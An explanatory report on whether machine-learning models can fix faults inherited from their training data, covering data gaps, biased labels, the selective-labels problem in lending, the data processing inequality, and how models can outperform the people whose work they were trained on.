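# Whether a model can correct problems that come from its own training data, and the limits of fixes made after training

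## What does it mean for a problem to come from the training data?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers by going through a collection of examples, the training set, and making small changes to the numbers so that the program's output fits the examples better. For a program that scores patients, one example might be a year of a patient's insurance claims and a label, which is the answer the program should give. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text, and the answer is the next token (a word or part of one).

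A model can draw only on its training data, what its designers build in, and any source of information that someone connects to it later. Faults in the data therefore tend to become faults in the model. The practical question is whether people can repair them after training.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a generative model as a family of probability distributions p_θ, with parameters θ, trained so that p_θ ≈ p_data, where p_data is the unknown distribution the examples came from. Because this goal is defined by the data rather than the world, a model that met it perfectly would match the process that produced the data, including every accident of who owned a camera, who saw a doctor and who wrote things down.

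### What a model keeps

A trained model is far smaller than its training set. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. To find out how much a model can store, they trained small language models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can retain them only by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of its training text.

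That fraction is only a rough guide. The largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed their method with a different family of networks, found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues separate information about a particular dataset from information about the process that generated it, and they call the latter generalisation. For example, a model that gives all 31 digits of 2^100 may have seen them before, or it may be able to multiply. They measure memorisation by compression, counting an example as memorised to the extent that the model shortens its encoding beyond what a good general model of the same kind of text could manage. In their experiments on real text, models memorised specifics until their capacity was full, and with still more data, reusable patterns began to replace those specifics.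 Because a model has so little room, a single odd document will usually leave little trace, but training retains patterns that recur across millions of documents, including unwanted ones.

### Pretraining and post-training

Language models go through several rounds of training, whereas models that produce credit scores or medical risk scores usually go through one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which parameters start at random values, pretraining on large bodies of text produces a base model, and post-training adapts that model to tasks such as following instructions.

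*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the stages compare in size. The team's largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages in pretraining, where the team says it gained "most of its knowledge". A shorter stage called mid-training followed, with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Frontier models in general now include this stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). In K2-Horizon the model was still learning to predict the next token during mid-training, so this report groups it with pretraining. In post-training, the model practised in settings such as a search engine or a simulated customer conversation, an automatic checker scored the outcome, and the training procedure strengthened whatever had succeeded. The last step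 was training on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, about 2 percent of the pretraining volume.

Models pick up associations early in this sequence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved snapshots of language models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped ("lazy" Italians) and one reversed ("diligent" Italians), and recorded which sentence each model rated as more probable. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for the stereotype rose most sharply within the first 7 percent of pretraining. It was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the model's training text. This correlation does not establish the cause, but it is expected if models learn stereotypes the same way they learn grammar and idiom.

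### Four kinds of data problem

"Bad data" covers at least four different faults, and they call for different repairs.

A *gap* is information about the world that the training data never recorded. For example, researchers have built many polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease, using data from people of European ancestry. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which such scores were on average several times more accurate for people of European ancestry than for people of African ancestry. Accuracy fell roughly in line with genetic distance from the original group. The code runs correctly and the internal validation looks fine, but the study didn't include the people who could have supplied the missing information.

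A *recorded error* is an entry that is in the data but is wrong or noisy. For example, a pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, has proposed new guidance on oximeters because their accuracy differs somewhat between lighter and darker skin. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that studies comparing oximeters with direct measurements of arterial blood found that they may miss low oxygen in people with darker skin. A model trained on oximeter readings would learn from the wrong readings as if they were correct, since it took a second instrument to expose the error.

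A *skew* is an association or proportion in the data that differs from the world, or that users do not want a model to reproduce. It can arise even when every entry is correct. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found women presented as younger than men across occupations and social roles, although US census figures show no systematic age difference in the workforce. Some of their image sets give the true ages of the celebrities pictured, so the skew in those sets comes from which photographs were selected, not from wrong labels. Nine language models carried the same association, and when the researchers had ChatGPT generate about 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study.

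The remaining fault is a *wrong target*, where the label stands for something other than what the users want to know. In the standard example, American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score. Its maker had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

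The score predicted costs well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the relationship between cost and illness differed between the groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a difference they attributed to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, even though the score did not use race.

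To estimate how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then changed only the label, using the same hospital data and training method to build predictors of three different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The maker of the score confirmed the problem on its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the same patients, inputs and training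 process, a new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 percent.

This repair was easy because the hospitals had already recorded patients' illnesses. If nobody had recorded diagnoses, the data would have had a gap as well as a wrong target, and there would have been nothing to build a new label from. Other problems also fit more than one category. Adebamowo and colleagues describe clinical datasets that mark untested patients as free of disease. These entries are recorded errors, but the underlying problem is a gap, because the patients were never tested. Changing the entries to "unknown" makes the records accurate but doesn't show whether the patients have the disease.

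### Where a fix can act

People can intervene at five points between the raw data and a model's answers. A fix is post-hoc if it comes after the main training.

| Where the fix acts | What changes | Example | Post-hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples, their weights or their labels | Predicting illness in place of cost | No |
| Training procedure | The goal that training pursues | A penalty whenever a second network can guess a person's group from the predictions | No |
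| Internals of the finished model | Stored vectors, weights or intermediate signals, edited directly | Deleting one direction from a set of word vectors | Yes |
| Outputs | Scores, decisions or text | A separate decision threshold for each group | Yes |
| Further training | Weights, through new examples, preferences or rewards | Post-training of a language model | Yes |

Other writers classify fixes slightly differently. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses three categories, for fixes before, during and after training. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) uses four and groups instruction tuning, a form of further training, with changes to data. This report classifies fixes by when they happen relative to training. When the maker of the health score retrained it with a new label, that counts as a fix to the data,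 even though hospitals had been using the old version for years.

Post-hoc fixes are popular because they adjust a model's outputs without requiring access to how it was built. Narla points out that an organisation that buys a model often lacks this access, and that the vendor retrains on its own schedule. However, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) observes that methods which change a model's parameters can affect its internal representations, whereas methods applied while the model runs affect only the behaviour it displays.

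Correcting the data before training may not fully remove the problem, though. Narla cites a study of hiring data in which resampling the records to equalise the groups seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures. But data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

A late fix can still work, and its timing matters less than the information it adds. Adebamowo and colleagues therefore seem to go slightly too far in holding that no fairness adjustment made after cost is chosen as a proxy can correct the misdescription in the target. In one of their simulations, Obermeyer and colleagues left the cost score alone, kept the number of places in each band of the score, and filled those places with the patients who had the most predicted chronic conditions. The resulting group was 26.9 percent Black, against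 18.3 percent when they filled the places at random. The adjustment came after the cost score was complete, and it worked because a second model supplied information about health that the score did not contain.

### Two claims about post-hoc fixes

Scepticism about repairing models after training rests on two claims, which often travel together.

One claim about gaps in training data is that no computation can recover what the data never recorded. Information theory gives this claim an exact form. The claim applies only when the fix uses nothing but the data and the model trained on them. A laboratory that fills a gap in genetic data by sequencing several thousand more people of African ancestry does not refute it, because the laboratory is collecting new data.

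The other claim is that a fix may hide what a model learned without removing it. This is called masking, and it means that the measured symptom improves while whatever the model learned, or lacks, stays the same. The claim is mainly about skews, and it is empirical, so it could hold for one method and fail for another. There are reasons to take it seriously. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that the good behaviour instilled by retraining does not withstand small changes to the weights, and Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left the internal pattern behind stereotyped preferences largely as it was. Those stereotypes were barely hidden, since they still showed up plainly in the sentence test.

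Evidence for either claim does little for the other, because the faults run in opposite directions. In a gap the model has too little, and in a skew it has something its users would rather it did not have. Suppose engineers found a way to delete any association from a model completely. Polygenic scores would be no better for Nigerian patients, since there is no false belief in them to delete. Now suppose the reverse, that every deletion method ever tried turned out to be masking. That would be bad news about the methods, and it would leave open whether a better one exists, because removing the link between women and youth does not require a single new fact about any woman. (Someone did need the census to notice that the link was false, but that is one table of figures, not a new training set.)

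The health-cost algorithm is often cited as grounds for general pessimism about biased data, but it does not support that view. The data already included facts about illness, and the maker retrained the score on a better label rather than trying to remove something from a finished model.

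## Why can no later processing recover what the data never recorded?

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. It approves 600, and 540 of those repay. It rejects the other 400, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. The lender is thinking of approving more people, so it wants to know what share of all 1,000 would have repaid.

A lender's records show 1,000 applications, of which it approved 600 and rejected 400. Of the approved applicants, 540 repaid and 60 defaulted. At least two worlds fit these records. In world A, 360 of the rejected applicants would have repaid. That is 90 percent, the same rate as among the approved, so the lender has been turning away good customers, and the overall repayment rate would be 90 percent. In world B, only 80 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender judged well, and the overall rate would be 62 percent.

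Any procedure that works only from those files gets the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both. This is true of simple averages, neural networks, and methods not yet invented, and a faster computer doesn't change it. An answer of 90 percent is right in world A but 28 points too high in world B. Splitting the difference at 76 percent gives an error of 14 points in either world.

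The files do rule out some answers. The overall repayment rate is at least 54 percent, because 540 applicants repaid. It is at most 94 percent, because 60 are known to have defaulted, and it would reach that only if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. Any rate between these bounds is possible, and the 40-point gap equals the share of applicants whose outcome is missing.

To tell which world it is in, the lender can lend to 50 rejected applicants chosen at random. About 45 will repay in world A and about 10 in world B. If the lender takes 28 or more repayments to mean world A and fewer to mean world B, its chance of being wrong is below one in a million. If 45 repay, it can estimate the overall rate at about 90 percent, give or take 3 points. If 10 repay, it can estimate the rate at about 62 percent, give or take 4 points, but it will have lost money on 40 loans. The 50 have to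 be chosen at random because if loan officers picked the most promising rejected applicants, the lender would learn little about the rest.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this pattern, in which the data contain outcomes only for cases where somebody made a particular decision. In the paper's main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

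D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model could do better than its loan officers. If the model would have rejected someone the officers had approved, the company could easily check the repayment record. But it had no such record for people the model would have approved and the officers had turned down, because they never got the loan.

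So past decisions are much better evidence about whom to stop lending to than about whom to start lending to. In the example above, the lender could work out exactly what would have happened under a model that approved only 500 of its 600 borrowers. A model that added 100 of the rejected applicants would leave 100 outcomes unknown. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that handles such cases by computing the result twice, once as if all the new borrowers default and once as if they all repay.

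The economist Charles Manski worked out the general form of these bounds, beginning in 1989. For the lender, it starts from an identity:

P(repay) = P(repay | approved) × P(approved) + P(repay | rejected) × P(rejected)

The vertical bar means "among those who were". The files supply every number on the right except one, so the right side becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + (unknown) × 0.4. Setting the unknown to 0 gives a lower bound of 54 percent, and setting it to 1 gives an upper bound of 94 percent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that without further assumptions the width of such bounds always equals the probability that an outcome is missing.

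That result does not depend on sample size. With a million applicants and 600,000 approvals, the lender would know the approved group's repayment rate almost perfectly, but the bounds would still be 54 and 94 percent. Econometricians therefore distinguish statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski writes that identification problems "may be mitigated only by collecting better data".

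Bounds this wide are unpopular. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of incomplete surveys in 1954, but Manski recounts that Cochran later played it down because the resulting figures were too large to be useful. The complaint is fair, since a bank can't do much with "between 54 and 94 percent". The usual remedy is to add an assumption, but the extra precision then comes from that assumption.

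### What assumptions can and cannot replace

The most common assumption is that the outcomes are *missing at random*, which means that among applicants with the same recorded attributes, such as income and existing debts, the rejected would have repaid at the same rate as the approved. The rejections themselves need not be random. If the lender recorded no attributes at all, this assumption implies an overall repayment rate of 90 percent, as in world A. That is implausible if the lender rejected people because it expected them to default.

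The assumption is more plausible when records are good. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that it holds if a lender decides using only attributes that are also available to the model. It fails if, for example, an employee overrules the automatic score and rejects an applicant because of a court judgment that is not in the model's data. The outcomes are then *missing not at random*, because the unrecorded reason for the rejection is also related to whether the applicant would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues add that nobody can tell from real lending data which situation applies.

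Correction is also difficult when no hidden factor is at work. If a lender rejects everyone below some income, there are no approved applicants with incomes that low to compare them with. A common correction gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but Kozodoi and colleagues note that this cannot add kinds of applicant that appear only among the rejected. A model has to extrapolate below the cut-off, where two curves that fit the approved applicants equally well may give different predictions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise conclude that standard corrections for selection often fail on this kind of data, "even if there are no unobservables".

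How much this matters varies from lender to lender. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved normally, 39 percent went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. Unusually, Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have rejected, and 66 percent of those loans went bad. Anyone who assumed that the approved borrowers were typical of all applicants would have underestimated the share of bad loans by 27 percentage points. The company had 2,409 recorded features for every applicant, so the gap was not caused by having too little information about each person.

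An experiment in South Africa had a very different result. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a lender whose officers sorted rejected applicants into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal cases for approval. The officers, who had a financial incentive to be careful, complied only 53 percent of the time, which produced 172 loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5 percent of these in full, against 76.4 percent of the 1,405 loans that officers had approved in the usual way. So at the margin, this lender was rejecting people who were almost as reliable as its customers, as its senior managers had suspected.

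The South African experiment also shows that an imperfect test can leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. Karlan and Zinman's counts imply that before the experiment, the repayment rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from about 37 to 89 percent. The 172 extra loans narrow that range only to about 41 to 87 percent. Narrowing it further would require assuming that the untested applicants resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful because officers chose whom to approve and left out all the hopeless cases.

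### The data processing inequality

Nothing in the lender's files separates world A from world B. Most data do carry some information about the question, mixed with noise. Information theory extends the argument to these cases by measuring information in bits.

The starting point is entropy, H(X), which measures uncertainty about a quantity X. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

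I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is never negative, and is zero when X and Y are unrelated. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | W), measures how much Y reduces uncertainty about X when W is already known.

Now let X be whatever feature of the world one cares about, D the training data and Z the trained model. If the training procedure has no source of information about X other than the data, then the three form a chain:

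X → D → Z

The world shapes the data, the data shape the model, and there is no other route from X to Z. Formally, P(Z | X, D) = P(Z | D), so that once the data are known, learning the truth about X would not change anyone's expectations about the model. The data processing inequality states that in any such chain

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. It uses the chain rule for information, according to which the information in a pair equals the information in one member plus whatever the other adds. The rule works in either order, so there are two ways to write what the data and the model together reveal about X:

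I(X; D, Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z | D)

I(X; D, Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z)

Because the model depends on X only through the data, it adds nothing for someone who already has the data, and I(X;Z | D) = 0. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D | Z)

The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D), which completes the proof.

The last term, I(X;D | Z), is the information about X that the data contains but training lost. If an engineer edits the finished model using no other information, the chain becomes X → D → Z → Z′, and the same proof gives I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z). The limit on what an engineer can recover about X is therefore lower with only the model than with access to the data. For example, the hospital records included diagnoses that the cost score left out.

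Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and an observer reports the result but gets it wrong 10 percent of the time. Before the report, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterward, there is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

Suppose a second person hears only the report and passes it on, also with a 10 percent chance of error. The final message is correct if both people got it right or both got it wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The remaining uncertainty is 0.68 bits, so the message now carries only 0.32 bits.

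Suppose the second person instead looks at the coin independently, again with a 10 percent chance of error. The two reports agree 82 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right in 81 cases out of 82, which leaves about 0.095 bits of uncertainty. They disagree the other 18 percent of the time, which leaves the full bit. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 0.26 bits, so the two reports together carry about 0.74 bits of information about the coin.

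| What the guesser has | Information about the coin | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% |
| One report | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| That report, passed on with 10% noise | 0.32 bits | 82% |
| Two independent reports | 0.74 bits | 90% |

### Where new information can enter

The randomness in training procedures, such as random starting parameters, random example order and the sampling of language models' answers, adds no information about the world. If R stands for all of this randomness, the chain rule gives I(X; D, R) = I(X;D) + I(X;R | D), and the last term is zero because the random numbers have nothing to do with X. The lender could toss a coin for each rejected applicant and record "repaid" or "defaulted", but the tosses would look the same in world A as in world B. In the experiment with 50 loans, the random draw made the sample representative, and the information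 came from what the borrowers did afterwards.

The way out is a route from X to the model that bypasses the original data. Li and colleagues call anything that supplies one an external signal, S. The model is now a function of the data, the signal and the internal randomness, so the chain becomes X → (D, S) → Z. Applying the inequality to this chain, and then the chain rule, gives

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X; D, S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S | D)

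The signal S raises the upper bound on the model's information about X by I(X;S | D), the information S carries about X beyond what was already in the data D. The theorem still holds, because the model is still limited by what it receives, which now includes the signal.

The condition "given D" matters because new data may repeat what D already contains. In the coin example, the second observer's report carries 0.53 bits by itself but adds only 0.21 to the first, because the two mostly repeat each other. Similarly, a lender could buy another bank's files and get a lot of data, but if that bank used the same cut-off, the files would add almost nothing about people below it. Fifty random loans are far less data, but for someone who starts out thinking world A and world B equally likely, they supply nearly all of the one bit there is to learn, while the original files supply none of it.

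The signal can come from sources other than new examples. Li and colleagues count proof checkers, tests that run a program's code, and fixed scoring rules. Even if a language model writes all the candidate answers itself, a test that discards the wrong ones adds outside information. But the signal has to stay independent of the model. If the judge changes along with the model it judges, the model is again learning only from its own output, and the outlook for models trained that way is poor.

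An assumption adds information only if it rests on outside evidence. An analyst might tell the model that rejected applicants default at three times the usual rate. If that figure comes from another lender's experiment, it is an external signal. If the analyst made it up, the model's answers will become more definite with no new evidence to support them.

### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't determine how close a particular model comes to it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, stress that with finite time and computing power, different methods can extract different parts of the same information. Computation can make information already in the data usable, which is one way a model can surpass its data. So a model's failure at a task is weak evidence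 that its training data lacked what the task needs.

Lending provides another example. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a method that takes a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants, guesses whether each would have repaid, and adds them to the training data. Training required no new loans because Monedo already had the rejected applications on file, which a model trained only on approved borrowers had not used. The researchers compared the two models on the randomly approved loans. Among the applicants each model ranked as safest, the share of bad loans fell from 23.9 percent with the model trained only on approved borrowers to 22.1 percent with the new method, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 percent.

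That is a modest gain, and the researchers describe inferring the outcomes of rejected applicants as a hard problem with limited potential. In their simulations, where they knew every applicant's outcome, the method recovered about a quarter of what was lost because outcomes were missing. A cruder version, which marks every rejected applicant as a defaulter, raised the share of bad loans in the Monedo test to 31.4 percent. The researchers warn that tests on approved borrowers give misleading results for such methods, so they used the random loans to choose between them.

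The inequality also doesn't prevent accuracy from rising without new information. Suppose the coin's observer always reports the opposite of what they think they saw. The reports are now right only 10 percent of the time, but they still carry 0.53 bits, and anyone who knows about the habit can reverse them and be right 90 percent of the time. Moving a badly placed approval threshold can raise accuracy in the same way. Information can also rise without accuracy rising. As the table shows, a second independent report raises the information from 0.53 to 0.74 bits without making the best guess right any more often. The guesser does learn when to be confident, since two matching reports are almost 99 percent reliable and two conflicting ones are worthless.

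Finally, the inequality cannot show that a given dataset has a gap, because it takes I(X;D) as given. Anyone who claims that the data lack the answer has to establish that separately. The lender example suggests doing so by describing two worlds that differ on the question but would leave exactly the same records. This can be harder than it seems, because data sometimes contain the answer indirectly.

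Suppose the lender has two loan officers and randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each. The strict officer's files are the ones described above, with bounds of 54 and 94 percent. The lenient officer approves 800 applicants, of whom 580 repay, which gives bounds of 58 and 78 percent. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have nearly the same overall repayment rate, and that rate has to lie within both ranges, so between 58 and 78 percent. This rules out World A, where the rate is 90 percent, without any new loans. Manski describes this way of intersecting bounds, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the underlying idea to machine learning: an applicant whom one decision-maker rejected might have received a loan from another and so left a repayment record.

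## How can a model surpass the data it was trained on?

The data processing inequality, which holds that processing data never adds information, seems to conflict with experience, because models often do better than their data. Researchers have trained chess programs on the games of weak players, and the programs ended up playing better than those players. Another program reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games. In December 2026 a language model settled a mathematical question that had been open for decades, so the answer can't have been in its training set.

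A model can surpass its training data in at least three ways. It can pool the partial knowledge of many people, work out things that its data imply but don't state, and practise against a rule that determines whether it succeeded. Together these refute the claim that a model is only as good as its data. The inequality still holds in all three cases, though the reason isn't obvious.

### Averaging out independent errors

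Suppose 25 people label the same set of scans, half of which show a tumour. Each person is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error on a scan doesn't make the next person any more likely to err on it. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of the 25 are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(25−k) ≈ 0.983, summing over k from 13 to 25

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 25 people are right. A model that learns to give the majority label will be right about 98 percent of the time, although nobody who labelled the scans was right more than 70 percent of the time.

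One label carries about 0.12 bits of information about whether a scan shows a tumour. The 25 labels together carry about 0.93 bits. The majority verdict carries less, about 0.87 bits, because it discards the size of the majority. So the model outperforms every labeller while holding slightly less information than the full set of labels, as the inequality requires. When people say a model "beat its data", they usually mean it outperformed the individuals who supplied the data.

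Averaging therefore repairs recorded errors without any new data, provided the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the labellers all studied the same textbook, which is misleading about one kind of scan. On nine scans in ten, each labeller is right 75 percent of the time, and on the tenth only 25 percent. Each labeller's overall score is still 70 percent, but the majority is now right only about 90 percent of the time, and a million labellers would do no better. A cleverer method could not find the bad scans from the votes either, because a split of 19 to 6 looks the same whether the 19 are right or the textbook has misled them.

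*Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that something the voters share has pushed each of them below 50 percent accuracy. Shared influences that make a question harder without pushing voters below that point only increase the number of voters needed. The pulse oximeters described earlier have an error that more readings don't remove, since taking 25 readings from a device that reads too high on darker skin gives a consistent result that is still too high.

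Language models share many errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Asking several leading models is therefore a much weaker check than asking the same number of independent experts.

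### Models that outperform the people they imitate

A single model trained on many people's work can perform this kind of vote internally. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the first formal account of the effect. They define transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

The researchers trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or shown a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The researchers then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

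The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. If a fifth of them would blunder in some position, the model blunders there a fifth of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this set-up, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near 0, the model always plays the move it rates as most probable. That amounts to a vote among the players, and if they blunder in different ways, a good move gets more votes than any of the blunders.

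At the lowest temperature, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of roughly 1,500. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions where a bad move greatly reduces the chance of winning. Compared with a temperature of 1, the estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

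The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. On their account, players rated 1,500 lack the same skills as one another. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the higher-rated dataset, which supports this explanation. Three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern fits the labelling example. The researchers also point out that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

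Some of the same researchers followed up with *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They built a database of facts about fictional people and places, which let them control exactly what each simulated expert knew. Each expert believed some of the facts and held false versions of the others. The researchers generated paragraphs from each expert's beliefs and trained a language model on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

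The vote works here even though most of the voters are wrong, because about 20 experts give the right answer to a typical question while the other 80 split among many different wrong ones. On the tumour scans, there is only one possible wrong answer, so voters who were right 20 percent of the time would nearly always produce a wrong majority.

Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes the vote fail, but they show that a model can still succeed if people write mostly about what they know. When each simulated expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts and mostly kept to them, a model trained on enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. Lawyers comment on law more often than other people do, so this may partly explain how language models come to know more than any one author. But people still have to have written the right answer often enough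 to outweigh the wrong ones.

### Drawing out consequences

Sometimes the data imply an answer that nobody wrote down. Suppose one expert writes that Ada works for a certain firm, and another writes which city the firm is in. Neither expert knows which city Ada's employer is in, but someone who reads both accounts can work it out.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required combining facts from two experts. Their model knew nearly all of the individual facts. After training on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, it got 34 percent of the two-expert questions right, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing based on which words tend to occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60 percent. The data determined the answer to every question, so the inequality allowed a score of 100 percent, and the model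 fell short because it had trouble putting the facts together.

Mutual information doesn't account for this kind of difficulty, because its definition places no limit on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message can carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The encrypted message is close to useless to anyone else.

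Their remedy is to fix a set V of methods that the observer is able to use. If X is the quantity of interest and D the data, the usable information is

I_V(D → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | D)

where H_V(X | D) is the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, that any method in V achieves when it has the data. H_V(X) is the same without the data. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only realistic ones, decryption increases the usable information, and so can other computation. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, which is accurate for their new quantity and leaves the theorem about mutual information as it was.

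Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the idea further. They start from three statements that follow from standard information theory and seem wrong in practice:

- Deterministic computation can't increase information. Yet artificial data improve models, and mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms.
- The order of the data doesn't affect how much information they contain. Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.
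- A model trained to match its data can at best reproduce the process that generated them. Yet models seem to learn structure that the process never used.

Finzi and colleagues attribute all three conflicts to the assumption of unlimited computing power. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data D within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

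The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. For the best program, P*, they define

- epiplexity: S_T(D) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(D) = E[log₂ 1/P*(D)]

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. A string of alternating zeros and ones has very little of either. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives heads a 50 percent chance every time predicts the tosses as well as any other program.

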